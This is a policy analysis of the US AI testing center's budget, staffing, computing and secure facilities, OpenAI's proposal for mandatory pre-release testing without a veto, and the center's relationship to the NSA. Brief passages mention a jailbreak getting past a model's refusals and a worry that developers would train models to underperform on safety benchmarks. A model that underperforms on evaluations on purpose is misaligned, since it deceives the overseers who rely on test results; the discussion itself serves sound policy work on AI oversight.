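The size of the raise can't be much of an obstacle. In November the administration asked Congress for as much as $50.1 billion to modernize air traffic control, roughly 3,000 times the center's proposed raise. The center's difficulty is that its money is a small part of a large bill that can't pass until Congress settles disputes over science, policing and space exploration. Congress could also give up on the bill and extend the 2026 levels for the whole year, as it did in 2025 with the previous year's levels. The center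 would then have no clear claim to the raise, even though neither party had openly opposed it.

### How many people work there

NIST counts staff in positions and full-time equivalents (FTEs). A position is a job in the budget, whether or not anyone holds it. An FTE is one person's full-time work for a year. NIST's figures below cover all its AI work.

| Fiscal year | Positions | FTEs | Kind of figure |
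|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 81 | 67 | Actual |
| 2026 | 93 | 82 | Planned under the 2026 law |
| 2027 | 127 | 111 | Planned if Congress grants the request |

The 2025 figures are reliable for NIST, but they do not give the number of these people who worked at the center. They do show that NIST's AI work was growing while its research programs as a whole shrank, from 2,675 positions in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026.

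The budget provides two rough estimates of the center's staff size. If the center's share of NIST's AI positions matched its share of NIST's AI funding, $11 million would correspond to about 18 positions. NIST also planned to create 34 positions with the center's $16.053 million budget increase, and at that ratio $11 million would support about 23. Both estimates could be well off, because the center may spend an unusual amount on computing or contractors. But they are consistent with ABC News's description of the center as "tiny" in November.

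With the 34 new positions, the center would have between 50 and 60, more than twice as many as now. NIST's list of these positions shows which skills it thinks the center lacks:

| Type of work | New positions |
|---|---|
| AI research and evaluation scientists | 10 |
| Research engineers and other research scientists | 4 |
| Computer, data and IT specialists | 8 |
| Senior specialists in offensive hacking | 2 |
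| Physical scientists | 2 |
| General technical staff | 2 |
| Standards | 1 |
| Management, analysis and support | 5 |

No position on the list has "biologist" in its title, although biological threats are one reason for the request and OpenAI had asked for more scientists with expertise in biological weapons. An evaluation scientist could be a biologist by training, and the two physical scientists could well be chemists. But NIST apparently expected most of the center's knowledge of weapons to keep coming from outside it.

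Some of the center's expertise comes from other agencies, through the taskforce on national security risks and the specialists who help the center review its tests. NIST's position counts presumably leave these people out, since they work for their own agencies. A headcount therefore understates the expertise the center can call on. It is a better guide to how much work the center can schedule for itself, because other agencies may need their experts back at any time.

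The number of people who have left is also unclear. ABC News reported in November that the center had "experienced departures", without giving a number, and that it had no permanent leader after the rapid turnover of its directors. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration was planning in October to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. Officials that senior are probably among the hardest staff to replace, and the three would be roughly one in seven of the center's staff if the estimate of about 20 positions is right.

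The three may have changed bosses but kept doing the same tests. Reuters wrote that they would report to two White House officials, and an Associated Press story published by ABC News later described an informal arrangement in which officials of the center reported to a White House office. Some people argue that closer ties to the White House could make the center more prominent and perhaps bring it more money, according to the Associated Press. As of early December, there was no sign of this in the House or Senate summaries.

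### Pay and hiring

The center hires for technical jobs under NIST's own pay system, which groups salaries into broad bands. NIST budgeted average salaries of $143,913 and $169,279 for the two highest bands of scientists and engineers, and put 10 of the 34 new positions in the top band. A general cap limits most civil service salaries to a little under $200,000, while leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times that much.

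More money for the center would therefore let it hire more people but not, by itself, pay each of them much more. Some good researchers will accept lower pay to do public service or to get access to models from several companies. Others may come for a few years early in their careers and then leave for one of the companies whose models they tested. This would help the companies understand the center's methods, but the center would have to keep training replacements, and an employee who hopes to work at OpenAI may be reluctant to criticize its models.

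H.R. 9363 would let the center hire up to 15 technical experts under special rules. That is a large number compared with the center's current staff, but fewer than half of the 34 positions NIST wanted to add.

Because hiring takes time, NIST assumed that the center's 34 new positions would be empty for about a quarter of their first year and provide 25 FTEs. Salaries would cost $3.7 million that year and $4.9 million in a year with every position filled. With benefits, the first-year cost would be about $5.1 million, slightly less than a third of the budget increase.

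That schedule was out of date by December. If Congress had approved the full raise on December 11, when the stopgap was due to expire, less than ten months of the fiscal year would have remained. The new employees would have had to start by early January, on average, to provide 25 FTEs. Federal agencies rarely hire that fast, and experts without security clearances must get them to do classified work. Even a generous appropriation would probably not have given the center a much larger staff before the second half of 2027.

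### Comparison with the British institute

The center's $10 million is about one-eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to ABC News. That implies a British budget of about $80 million, which is plausible because the British government committed an initial £100 million in 2023 to the task force that became the institute. But that was start-up funding for more than one year, so it is not enough to verify the exact ratio.

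On the same figures, the administration's request would raise the center's budget to about a third of the British institute's, and the $20 million in H.R. 9363 would raise it to a quarter. The $100 million in the broader House draft would exceed the British institute's implied budget, but that money would also have to pay for the center's new regulatory work.

The comparison makes the American government's effort look smaller than it is. The National Security Agency has a leading role in judging how good new models are at cyberattacks, and its costs are not in the center's budget. The Energy Department's laboratories contribute knowledge about weapons, and NIST spends about $45 million a year on other AI work, some of which the center can use. An official total for American spending on AI testing would be fairer to compare with the British figure, but much of that spending would be classified.

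A budget ratio is also a poor guide to the institutes' relative staff sizes, because salaries differ between the two countries and the institutes may spend different shares of their money on computing, grants and contracts. In the joint tests of 2024, the British institute sorted its hacking tasks by skill and difficulty, while the center used a public benchmark, which may reflect their difference in capacity. Two evaluations are too few to show that money was the reason. Still, writing private tasks takes experts' time, and an office with about 20 positions and six official functions has few people to spare for it.

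## What more money would pay for

OpenAI asked Congress to fund the center but did not say how much money the center needed. The administration's request for fiscal 2027 would add about $17 million for staff, contracts and equipment, which NIST estimates is enough to double the number of evaluations the center publishes. The request does not cover building a secure facility or set aside money for the new duties OpenAI proposed.

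### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), lists five steps that should come before the center takes on major new duties. Congress would make the center permanent, with "sufficient funding". Its director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior Cabinet-level official. The center could hire quickly and offer competitive pay, as the government did for CHIPS for America, a Commerce Department program that supports semiconductor factories and research. National security and scientific agencies would supply experts and data on cyberattacks and weapons. The center would get access to computers approved for classified work, which could belong to the center, another agency or a commercial provider.

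Only some of these steps depend on appropriations.

| Request | Money | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent center | A yearly appropriation | A statute |
| Director reporting to a Cabinet-level official | Almost none | A decision by the commerce secretary |
| Fast hiring and competitive pay | Higher salaries | Exemptions from civil service rules, granted by Congress |
| Experts and data from other agencies | Staff time, which the lending agencies may pay for | Orders from the White House, plus security clearances |
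| Classified computing | Little to borrow, a great deal to build | Agreements with whoever owns the computers |

A new reporting line would be the cheapest change. The center has no statute of its own, so Commerce Secretary Lutnick could take it out of NIST's chain of command without asking Congress. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would make that harder, because it places the center inside NIST and has the secretary act through the under secretary who runs NIST, though it allows the secretary to study making the center a separate agency of the department. The Great American AI Act draft, as printed for the U.S. House of Representatives, is closer to OpenAI's idea, because the secretary would set up the center and appoint its director directly.

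A higher-ranking director might get faster help from agencies such as the Energy Department, whose laboratories have no duty to assist the center. The director's rank and supervisor can both change without a larger budget. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Lutnick had invited two White House officials around April 2026 to help manage the center, which still had $10 million a year at the time.

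### Measuring how far AI speeds up AI development

The most urgent new task OpenAI proposes for the center is to measure recursive self-improvement, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. The center would develop the measurements with companies, academics, national security agencies and foreign partners. Frontier developers would then share their own figures with the center, and outside assessors would periodically check those figures.

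The blueprint does not propose a particular measure, and a simple one could mislead. Suppose a company gives similar programming tasks to two groups of engineers. The group without an AI model takes ten days and the group with one takes four, so the model makes this work 2.5 times as fast. If programming takes up half of a research project and the other half goes no faster, the project takes 50% + 20% = 70% as long as before, which makes it only about 1.4 times as fast. The company might report either 2.5 or 1.4.

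*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, is an annotated copy of the blueprint. Khan points out that there is no agreed measure of self-improvement and that whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. Under OpenAI's plan, the companies would help design the measure and supply the data. Khan accepts that the center needs their expertise, but wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over what goes into them.

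The work would probably need only a few specialists at first, ideally people who have done research at a frontier company. Access would be harder to arrange, because the center's agreements let it test models, while this work requires continuing information about how a company does its research. The administration's budget request does not mention self-improvement. The closest item is an assessment of "the state of AI progress", which the center could complete by comparing finished models.

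### Certified assessors and grants

OpenAI also proposed that the center write standards for technical assessments and certify private organizations to carry them out. Developers whose models passed certain capability thresholds would have to undergo these assessments periodically, and the center would receive the findings. Assessors would first look at self-improvement, models that companies use internally, the security of frontier models, and companies' internal monitoring and safeguards. These assessments are separate from the blueprint's annual audits, which check whether a company follows its own safety framework.

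The assessors could cover the months before release, which the center's current tests may miss because they come too late. But few organizations can do this work now, so OpenAI wants the center to be able to give grants and other support to assessment organizations, universities and technical institutions. Khan thinks such support is probably necessary, but warns that the choice of recipients will affect which methods survive.

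Khan also doubts that the system should be private. The government relies on certified private assessors for cloud computing because there are too many products for it to examine itself, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could start sooner, would not depend on fees from the companies they assess, and could work directly with classified information.

A rough calculation supports Khan on the numbers. If five developers each have two assessments a year, and each assessment takes six people one month, the work comes to 60 person-months, or five full-time staff. At $300,000 to $400,000 per person, they would cost $1.5 million to $2 million a year. A heavier schedule, with quarterly assessments by ten people for six weeks each, would need 25 staff and cost $7.5 million to $10 million a year. The center could afford the lighter schedule with a modest budget increase,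 but the heavier one would take more people than it now has. Khan acknowledges that the number of assessments could grow as companies produce more versions, and thinks a mix of government and private assessors is reasonable.

The Great American AI Act draft would create a rival system of licensed auditors. They would check compliance and also judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate. Under the draft, precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much harder to judge than whether a measurement is accurate, because an auditor would have to weigh, for example, gains in medical research against a small chance of a deadly attack.

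### The administration's plan and CAISI+

The administration would spend about $11 million of its new money on rapid testing of American and foreign systems for their capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". OpenAI's list does not include that last purpose, and the budget document does not explain how the center would test for it.

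NIST expected the center to publish eight evaluations in 2027 with the increase and four without it. From 2029, it expected twelve a year with the increase and five without. Dividing the program increase of $16.053 million by the number of extra evaluations gives about $4 million for each in 2027 and $2.3 million from 2029. This overstates the cost of a published evaluation, because the increase would also pay for unpublished tests of unreleased models. The target also depends on the center publishing its work, and ABC News reported in November that it had stopped doing so.

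A much larger plan comes from the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that works on science policy. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo by a policy fellow, proposes an enlarged center called "CAISI+".

| | Administration's request | CAISI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $27 million, including the existing base | $67 million to $155 million |
| Setup cost | None listed | $155 million to $275 million |
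| Staff | 34 new positions | 80 to 150 technical staff |
| Computing | No separate figure | A secure cluster, perhaps with 128 to 512 advanced chips |
| Secure facility | None listed | Its own site, cut off from outside networks |
| Main work | Rapid tests and published evaluations | Evaluations, emergency warnings and safety research |

The setup cost alone is 9 to 16 times the administration's $17 million increase. CAISI+ would do jobs the present center does not. Its director would be the principal adviser to the president and the National Security Council on AI risks, and could call emergency meetings of senior officials and submit warnings for the president's daily intelligence briefing. These powers themselves would cost little, but a useful warning would require experts who could assess a new threat within hours.

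The memo dates from soon after the center became CAISI, and its goal of full capacity by early 2027 is now out of reach. Its cost ranges are wide but still useful, because they include a secure building and the computing for it, which the administration's budget leaves out.

The Great American AI Act draft would give the center $100 million a year, which is within the memo's estimated range for running CAISI+ but would not also cover setting it up. The center would receive $300 million over the draft's three years, before any fees. Setup and three years of operation would cost at least $356 million by the memo's estimates.

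### Specialists

More specialists would let the center write private tests, read more transcripts of what models did, and examine two new releases at once. Some of this work requires people. A program can count the hacking challenges a model solved, but an experienced hacker has to judge whether a failed attack would have worked with one small correction.

The two plans would hire different mixes of staff. The memo recommends that 25% to 35% of CAISI+ staff work on security, including attempts to misuse models and studies of how attackers could turn them into weapons. Another 40% to 60% would do technical research. Only two of the 34 new positions in the administration's request have titles in offensive hacking. Some of NIST's evaluation scientists might do the same work, so the difference may be smaller than the titles suggest.

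Benefits add about 37% to the pay of NIST's planned new staff as a whole. At that rate, a scientist in its top pay band would cost about $232,000 a year. H.R. 9363 would let the center pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president's official salary, a little under $300,000. With benefits at the same rate, each could cost almost $400,000. These salaries would narrow the pay gap with industry for a few important jobs but not close it.

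The memo allows six months to a year to set up special hiring powers, then six months for CAISI+ to recruit its 80 to 150 technical staff. That seems too fast for a center with about 20 positions. Existing staff would have to interview and train several times their own number while still testing models.

OpenAI also suggests temporary government jobs for industry researchers, which could attract people who would never accept a permanent federal salary. Khan argues that the center would then need conflict-of-interest rules, such as barring staff from evaluating a former employer and making them wait before joining a company they had tested. The rules would be easy to write, but each one would make the jobs less attractive to the same small group of researchers.

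### Computing

Testing a model requires much less computing than training one, so Khan considers raw computing a smaller constraint than staff or classified systems. The center's own method gives an idea of the cost. Suppose it runs 285 hacking challenges ten times each, with a limit of one million weighted tokens per attempt. If a million weighted tokens cost $25, a full test of one model would cost at most:

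285 × 10 × $25 = $71,250

Raising the limit tenfold would increase the maximum cost to $712,500. A model's failure to solve the tasks would be more reassuring if it had longer to try. Computing is therefore cheap for a basic test but can become a large expense if the center wants to know how far a determined attacker could get.

The center also needs to own or rent computers to run open-weight models, such as the Chinese ones it evaluates. The memo cites a suggestion that a government evaluation cluster would need 128 to 512 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most advanced AI models. Meta used 16,000 GPUs to train one of its Llama models. If renting a GPU costs $3 an hour, running 128 continuously for a year would cost about $3.4 million, and running 512 would cost about $13.5 million.

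Rented computers can be ready within days for testing public models, but the rental price covers only ordinary commercial computing. It does not include the protection against foreign intelligence services that the center would need to hold the weights of an unreleased American model.

### Secure facilities

A secure facility would let the center examine a model's weights directly and use secret data in its tests. Testers could look for internal signs of deception, or compare the model's answers with classified weapons information without sending the answers or the information to a company's servers. The facility would also be an attractive target for thieves, because anyone who copied the weights could run the model elsewhere.

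The memo recommends a facility that meets Security Level 5, the highest level in a guide to protecting model weights that the research organization RAND published. The facility would have to withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments. The memo cites researchers at Gladstone AI, a security consulting firm, who found that existing data centers and AI companies lack the protection that powerful future systems will need. The center would therefore have to pay for new security research as well as construction.

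This would be the slowest purchase. Under the memo's schedule, planning would start immediately and construction 12 to 18 months later. The memo lists full capacity as possible from 18 months onward, which is hard to believe if construction has only just begun. NIST's budget also has no obvious place for the project. The slides by Gates and Szakal show no money for major construction in the 2027 request, and a cut in maintenance and repair funds from $128.0 million to $87.8 million.

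Borrowing a facility is more realistic in the near term. The memo suggests that within six months the center could arrange to use classified computers at Energy Department laboratories, and the center's 2026 agreements with developers already provide for classified testing. The center would have to wait its turn and follow the host's rules, which could be a serious problem if a company gives it only a week with a model. But a few months of borrowing would show how often the center needs a classified facility before Congress spends more than $100 million on one.

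### Biological and chemical tests

Better biological tests could settle questions that current ones leave open. The memo cites Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose evaluations could not rule out that it would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution. A stronger test might have shown that the model gave little real help, or that the danger was greater than the company thought.

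NIST's request gives no separate cost for biological and chemical tests. The cheapest work is writing questions and grading answers, which requires a few biologists and chemists with security clearances. Laboratory studies of uplift would cost more. For example, paying 40 volunteers $1,500 a week each for eight weeks would cost $480,000, not including supervisors, laboratory space and materials.

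A laboratory study would probably take most of a year, including recruitment, safety review and analysis, which is far too long to delay each new model. The center could instead study released models and compare the laboratory results with scores on written questions. If the scores predicted who succeeded in the laboratory, the center could use the questions to test later models quickly.

Help from other agencies would reduce the cost. NIST's plan includes $579,000 for goods and services from federal sources, enough for about three full-time staff at NIST's average cost. That is very little if the center has to pay for weapons experts at other agencies, but it may be enough if those agencies lend their experts for free, as OpenAI's proposal seems to assume. Khan warns that the center still lacks the clearances and usable channels it needs to receive classified data.

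### Outside contracts

The administration's plan depends on contractors about as much as on new employees.

| Planned use of the 2027 program increase | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 5.1 |
| Research and development contracts | 3.0 |
| Other services from outside the government | 2.1 |
| Communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges | 1.9 |
| Equipment | 1.8 |
| Grants | 0.8 |
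| Goods and services from federal sources | 0.6 |
| Travel, supplies, maintenance and printing | 0.7 |

Research contracts and other outside services together would cost $5.1 million, the same as pay and benefits. A contractor could write new chemistry questions, build simulated company networks for hacking tests, or supply a programmer for six months. The center could get this help without waiting to fill permanent positions, though it would still have to go through procurement and check the results. It would also need to know whether a contractor works for the developers whose models the contractor would help test.

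After the first year, filling all 34 positions for a full year would raise pay and benefits to about $6.8 million, assuming the same benefit rate. That would leave about $1.7 million less for everything else unless Congress raised the budget again. The center would therefore do well to buy things that last in the first year, such as equipment and private test sets.

The $829,000 for grants would pay for little of the network of assessors that OpenAI wants. It might support three or four small projects at $200,000 to $250,000 each. A new assessment company would need several specialists, its own computing and enough work to keep the specialists busy between contracts.

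### How far $17 million goes

The number of people the increase could support depends mostly on what else it has to cover. Assume that each specialist costs $300,000 to $400,000 a year in pay, benefits, office costs, travel and ordinary equipment. This is well above NIST's average, but reasonable for people with rare skills. If the center spent the whole $17 million on staff, it could employ:

$17 million ÷ $400,000 ≈ 42 people

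$17 million ÷ $300,000 ≈ 57 people

It would then have nothing left for large-scale computing, laboratory studies or outside contracts. The table includes money for rented GPUs at the same assumed price of $3 an hour.

| GPUs rented for a full year | Left for staff | Specialists at $400,000 | Specialists at $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $17.0 million | 42 | 57 |
| 128 | $13.6 million | 34 | 45 |
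| 512 | $3.5 million | 9 | 12 |

The middle row is the most sensible of the three because the center could support 34 to 45 specialists and keep a useful amount of computing available all the time. The large cluster would leave too few people to design tests for it. If the center also spent $3 million on laboratory studies and outside test writers, the number of specialists in the middle row would fall to about 27 to 35.

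NIST's planned program increase works out to about $472,000 for each of its 34 positions, which is in the same range. NIST expects to pay its new staff less, but to spend about two-thirds of the money on other things.

CAISI+ would cost more per person, about $840,000 to $1.03 million a year for each technical employee. At those rates, $17 million would support only 16 to 20 technical staff. The rates are too high for the center as it is, because they include security, administration and computing for a much more ambitious institution. But the cost per expert would rise quickly if the center had to hold its own copies of unreleased models.

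### Whether money is the limit

NIST's slow spending on AI in fiscal 2025 suggests that the center might not be able to use a much larger sum right away. But signing contracts and buying computing take less time than hiring permanent staff.

Federal pay is a stronger reason for doubt. Khan argues that hiring powers like those for CHIPS would speed up recruitment but not close the pay gap with industry. OpenAI presents the same powers as a way to offer competitive pay. Congress could combine faster hiring with the higher salaries in H.R. 9363. Paying 15 experts about $290,000 each instead of NIST's top-band average would cost roughly $2.5 million more a year with benefits. The center could not easily afford that on $10 million a year, so it needs both the authority and the money to pay these salaries.

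Money does little to speed up security clearances. A new biologist may spend months on unclassified tasks while investigators complete a background check. The center could reduce the wait by borrowing cleared staff from other agencies or recruiting from the national laboratories. But it cannot require agencies to lend their staff, so a White House order would probably help more than another million dollars.

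Turnover among directors may be the most serious problem. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April 2026. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, as Stanciuc reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). By November the head of NIST was also serving as the center's acting director. An acting director with another full-time job may put off deciding which specialists to hire and which tests to build. A permanent director would cost the center less than one GPU cluster, but even a good salary will not attract strong candidates who expect to lose the job within months.

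These problems don't make the administration's request too large. About two-thirds of it would pay for things other than staff, and the center could start buying many of them while it recruited. The problems are a stronger argument against a sudden jump to $100 million or more. Even Representative Obernolte, who proposed such a sum, withdrew it because the center's needs were still unclear.

A multi-year appropriation would help with recruitment as well as construction. The Federation of American Scientists recommends one, with a dedicated budget line for the center, a five-year authorization and an independent review after three years. A researcher thinking of leaving a well-paid job would then know that the center had money beyond September 30. Congress could also commit to the first group of hires without paying for the largest version of the center at once.

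## Testing before release without the power to block

OpenAI's blueprint would require developers to submit their most capable models to the center before release, but it would not let the center block a release. If the center missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model anyway. The rule's effect would therefore depend on how many models the center could test at once, and that capacity would depend on the funding Altman was seeking.

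### How the rule would work

OpenAI wants Congress to impose the requirement only once the center has enough expertise and capacity, but does not say who would decide when that is. If the commerce secretary decided, a secretary who disliked the rule could delay it for years by understaffing the center.

Once the rule took effect, a developer would submit any model above a capability threshold before releasing it to the public. The center would assess what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains with the safeguards on. It would then recommend mitigations, such as a stricter filter. The developer would decide whether to follow the advice and when to release the model, but it would have to publish the findings and explain its response.

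Suppose the center finds that a new model can write working attacks on hospital software and that a common jailbreak gets past its refusals. The center recommends fixing the jailbreak and giving the software's makers a month to repair their products. The evaluation rule would allow the developer to do both, to fix the jailbreak but launch on schedule, or to change nothing and publish its reasons.

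OpenAI also wants the law to define when a later version of a model needs a new evaluation, so that companies can keep releasing small improvements. A careless definition would let a developer make ten small updates that together produce a much more capable model, without a new evaluation. Congress could prevent this by requiring each update to be compared with the last version the center evaluated instead of the last version the developer released.

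### Why the deadline makes the rule depend on money

OpenAI would let a developer release a model without penalty if the center ran out of time because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints". It does not propose how many days the center should have. Without this exemption, developers could reasonably fear that an understaffed center would hold up a product indefinitely. But the exemption also lets them release untested models to the public when the center is short of staff.

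In the annotated copy of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan concludes that the requirement is only as strong as the center's capacity. Congress could therefore weaken the requirement just by underfunding the center. The phrase "other constraints" is also very broad. If a company supplied a faulty connection to its model and took two weeks to repair it, the company might still claim that the center had missed the deadline. A better law would count the time from when the testers had working access.

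In autumn 2026, Google released four models within seven weeks of announcing the first, which shows how quickly a queue can form. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*) and opened it to the public on October 13, according to a second post by Kavukcuoglu. It released three more models in November: Carbon on the 10th (*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), Hydrogen on the 12th (*Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*) and Neon on the 18th (*Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*).

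Suppose the law allows 30 days, an evaluation takes one team all 30, and Google submits each model exactly 30 days before its public release. Each team tests one model at a time, in order of arrival.

| Model | Submitted | Deadline and release | One team | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | September 13 | October 13 | On time | On time | On time |
| Carbon | October 11 | November 10 | 2 days late | On time | On time |
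| Hydrogen | October 13 | November 12 | 30 days late | On time | On time |
| Neon | October 19 | November 18 | 54 days late | 22 days late | On time |
| **Tested in time** | | | **1 of 4** | **3 of 4** | **4 of 4** |

A single team could raise its count of on-time evaluations to two by skipping Carbon and starting on Hydrogen on October 13, but that would be a bad choice. Google called Carbon its strongest model yet, according to Newsroom America's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, Genie 4 World Model* (2026), while it sells Hydrogen as a fast, cheap model for everyday tasks. If Congress judged the center by how many evaluations it finished on time, the center would have a reason to test the wrong models.

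The results change somewhat with the assumptions. If the rule covered only the most capable models, as OpenAI wants, it might exclude Hydrogen. Without Hydrogen, two teams could test the other three models in time, but one team would still finish only Argon. If each evaluation took 22 days, as the center's assessment of GLM-5.2 did, one team would finish two of the four models in time and two teams would finish three.

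Three teams of six would need 18 people, close to the estimated size of the whole center. At $300,000 to $400,000 per person, they would cost $5.4 million to $7.2 million a year. They would be idle for about 39% of the period from September 13 to November 18, because the four evaluations take 120 team-days and three teams have 198. With fewer teams, the center would miss deadlines whenever releases came close together, though a budget official might see the idle time as waste. Google is also only one of the five developers that have agreed to testing.

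Thirty days is also long by the industry's standards. Newsroom America reported that Google announced Carbon two weeks after Argon's rollout and was letting the US government and some trusted cyber defenders test it while the company refined its safeguards. Google released the model to the public about two weeks after announcing it. To finish before the release, a 30-day evaluation would have had to start about two weeks before the announcement.

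The blueprint gives developers one reason to want a late evaluation finished. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies stop using frontier models that have not undergone a recognized safety evaluation. A company that released a model after a missed deadline could sell it to the public but might lose government customers until the tests were done. However, the proposal refers to undergoing an evaluation and sets no passing score.

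### Voluntary tests, mandatory tests and approvals

The main alternatives are the present voluntary system and an approval requirement.

| | Voluntary testing | Mandatory testing without a veto | Approval requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to test | The developer | Congress, by law | Congress, by law |
| Who decides on release | The developer | The developer, after the test or the deadline | A government agency |
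| After a bad result | The developer may fix the model, delay it or release it anyway | The developer has the same choices but must publish the findings and its response | The agency can refuse to allow the release |
| Cost of delay | Whatever the developer accepts | At most the period set by law | Until the agency consents, unless the law sets a limit |

The Trump administration argues that voluntary testing lets the government start without waiting for Congress and rewrite the terms as models change. It also argues that this approach does not slow American companies down in their competition with China. The center's record gives the case for voluntary testing some support, since five developers agreed to testing that no law required. But a developer can decline, and one that does may launch a few weeks before a competitor that cooperates.

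**Mandatory testing without a veto** would remove that advantage for every model above the threshold. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter as thezvi, found the proposal hard to argue with, provided the tests have a time limit and do not block a release by themselves. He thinks such tests would help developers learn about their own models without losing much time. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), argued that a stronger center could shift policy toward preventing harm, which would be better than punishing a company after a catastrophe.

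Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, published the most prominent recent proposal for an **approval requirement** eight days after the blueprint appeared. Khan compares the framework to the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft. The government could block a model that failed its tests, or reverse a release. The advantage is that the government could act on a dangerous finding even if the developer disagreed with it or was under pressure to launch. The power to reverse a release would also help with dangers that short tests miss, though only for models that run on the developer's own computers.

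The value of a power to block releases depends on how accurate the tests are. Suppose that 5 of every 100 frontier models are too dangerous to release, and that the center's tests flag 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. For every 100 models tested, the center would flag 4 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones on average. An agency that blocked every flagged model would stop more than two safe models for each dangerous one, and would still approve one dangerous model.

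A second, independent test of the flagged models would reduce false alarms. With the same error rates, it would flag an average of 3.2 dangerous models and about one safe one, so 77% of the models the agency blocked would be dangerous. But it would take more time and miss another 0.8 dangerous models on average. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, which is a reason for caution about a veto based on test scores alone. Someone who thinks a single release could kill thousands of people may still accept many false alarms.

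A veto would also give developers more reason to game the tests. One reader of Mowshowitz's post worried that companies would train models to underperform on any benchmark that could be used to block a release. Publishing the results creates a weaker form of the same incentive, because a company can lose customers over an alarming report.

### What a developer could ignore

The blueprint is least clear about what should happen when a model does badly in testing. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that OpenAI calls for "appropriate safeguards" and "meaningful accountability mechanisms" without explaining what follows if tests suggest a model is too dangerous to release. Mowshowitz thinks million-dollar fines are far too small for companies of this size and that even billion-dollar fines probably would not be enough on their own. He wants the government to be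 able to force compliance. He also worries that officials might not enforce the law or might enforce it selectively.

OpenAI's answer relies on publicity and the courts. A developer that released a model against the center's advice would have to explain its decision publicly. The blueprint would also preserve liability for severe harms and give developers no blanket protection from lawsuits, so the center's warning could become powerful evidence for a victim who sued. But Khan notes that OpenAI states liability as a single principle and leaves lawmakers to write a workable standard. Liability also applies only after the damage is done, and it is a weak deterrent if the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

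Another reply is that the government would step in anyway. Mowshowitz expects that if a test result were alarming enough, the president and the national security agencies would act with or without specific authority, and the major developers would comply without being ordered to. This is plausible, because in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. But it weakens the claim that testing without a veto leaves the decision with developers. They would still face a veto in the worst cases, with no published standard, deadline or right of appeal. Congress could reasonably prefer a narrow emergency power that includes those three safeguards.

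### The center or the National Security Agency

OpenAI wanted the center to lead the evaluations, while the June 2026 executive order let the NSA decide which models to cover. According to SiliconANGLE, Lehane told Politico that the center had the "sophisticated testing" the job required and already had a close relationship with OpenAI and Anthropic. He also wanted clear criteria for when a model is capable enough to fall under the order, because companies could not tell how much scrutiny to expect from the NSA.

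Mowshowitz quotes a stronger reason from Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025. Ball argued that mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency is the way to keep testing from becoming a licensing system. A classified process could become a licensing system without anyone enacting one. If the threshold and the results are secret, a company has little basis for disputing officials' requests and may simply comply. Mowshowitz also opposes concentrating this power in the NSA.

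The civilian center has other advantages over the NSA. Its tests cover biology and chemistry as well as hacking, and it can publish more. Because the NSA collects foreign intelligence partly by exploiting software flaws, a developer may reasonably worry that the agency would keep quiet about a useful flaw the developer's model found. Foreign customers may worry about any NSA involvement.

The main argument for the NSA is its competence. The agency employs experienced hackers, knows classified details of what foreign governments can do, and already has secure computers and staff with clearances. The center is far smaller and has borrowed NSA specialists to review its own tests. The NSA is probably the better tester today for an urgent question about a model's hacking ability. Its distance from the industry may also help. The close relationship that Lehane praised makes access easier but could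 also make the center slower to criticize a company it depends on.

The two sides' positions are more similar than they seem, because OpenAI also wants the national security agencies to give the center staff and data. The NSA could run the hacking tests while the center set the published criteria and combined the results with those from other fields. They would still need to determine who decides when the NSA and the center disagree.

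### State laws and OpenAI's interest in the rules

OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws that regulate the same frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. It calls this approach "reverse federalism," in which states develop similar laws, Congress adopts their common parts, and a single national standard then replaces the state laws. States would keep their power over other matters, such as protecting children and the environment.

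Congress can cancel state laws on the day a bill takes effect, but Khan expects the federal system's testing methods, definitions and assessors to take years to build. In the meantime, the country could be left without working state or federal rules. OpenAI's text puts the framework first, which partly answers this criticism, but a framework can be adopted long before the center can test anything. A bill could avoid the gap by keeping state laws in force until the center had met its deadlines for, say, a full year.

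Mowshowitz accepts a deal of this kind in principle but wants Congress to override only the state provisions that the federal law replaces. If Congress barred states from regulating frontier risk altogether and then never acted again, the public would have given up a great deal for some modest transparency rules. The blueprint starts from state laws that are already compromises, and he fears that negotiation would weaken it further. He cites Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who liked much of the blueprint but was also very wary of overriding state laws.

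Critics also distrust OpenAI's motives. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) observed that companies calling for regulation tend to want a specific version of it. OpenAI can afford lawyers, auditors and a team to deal with the center, so mandatory tests would cost it relatively little. It would also gain from a rule that makes its competitors wait as long as it does.

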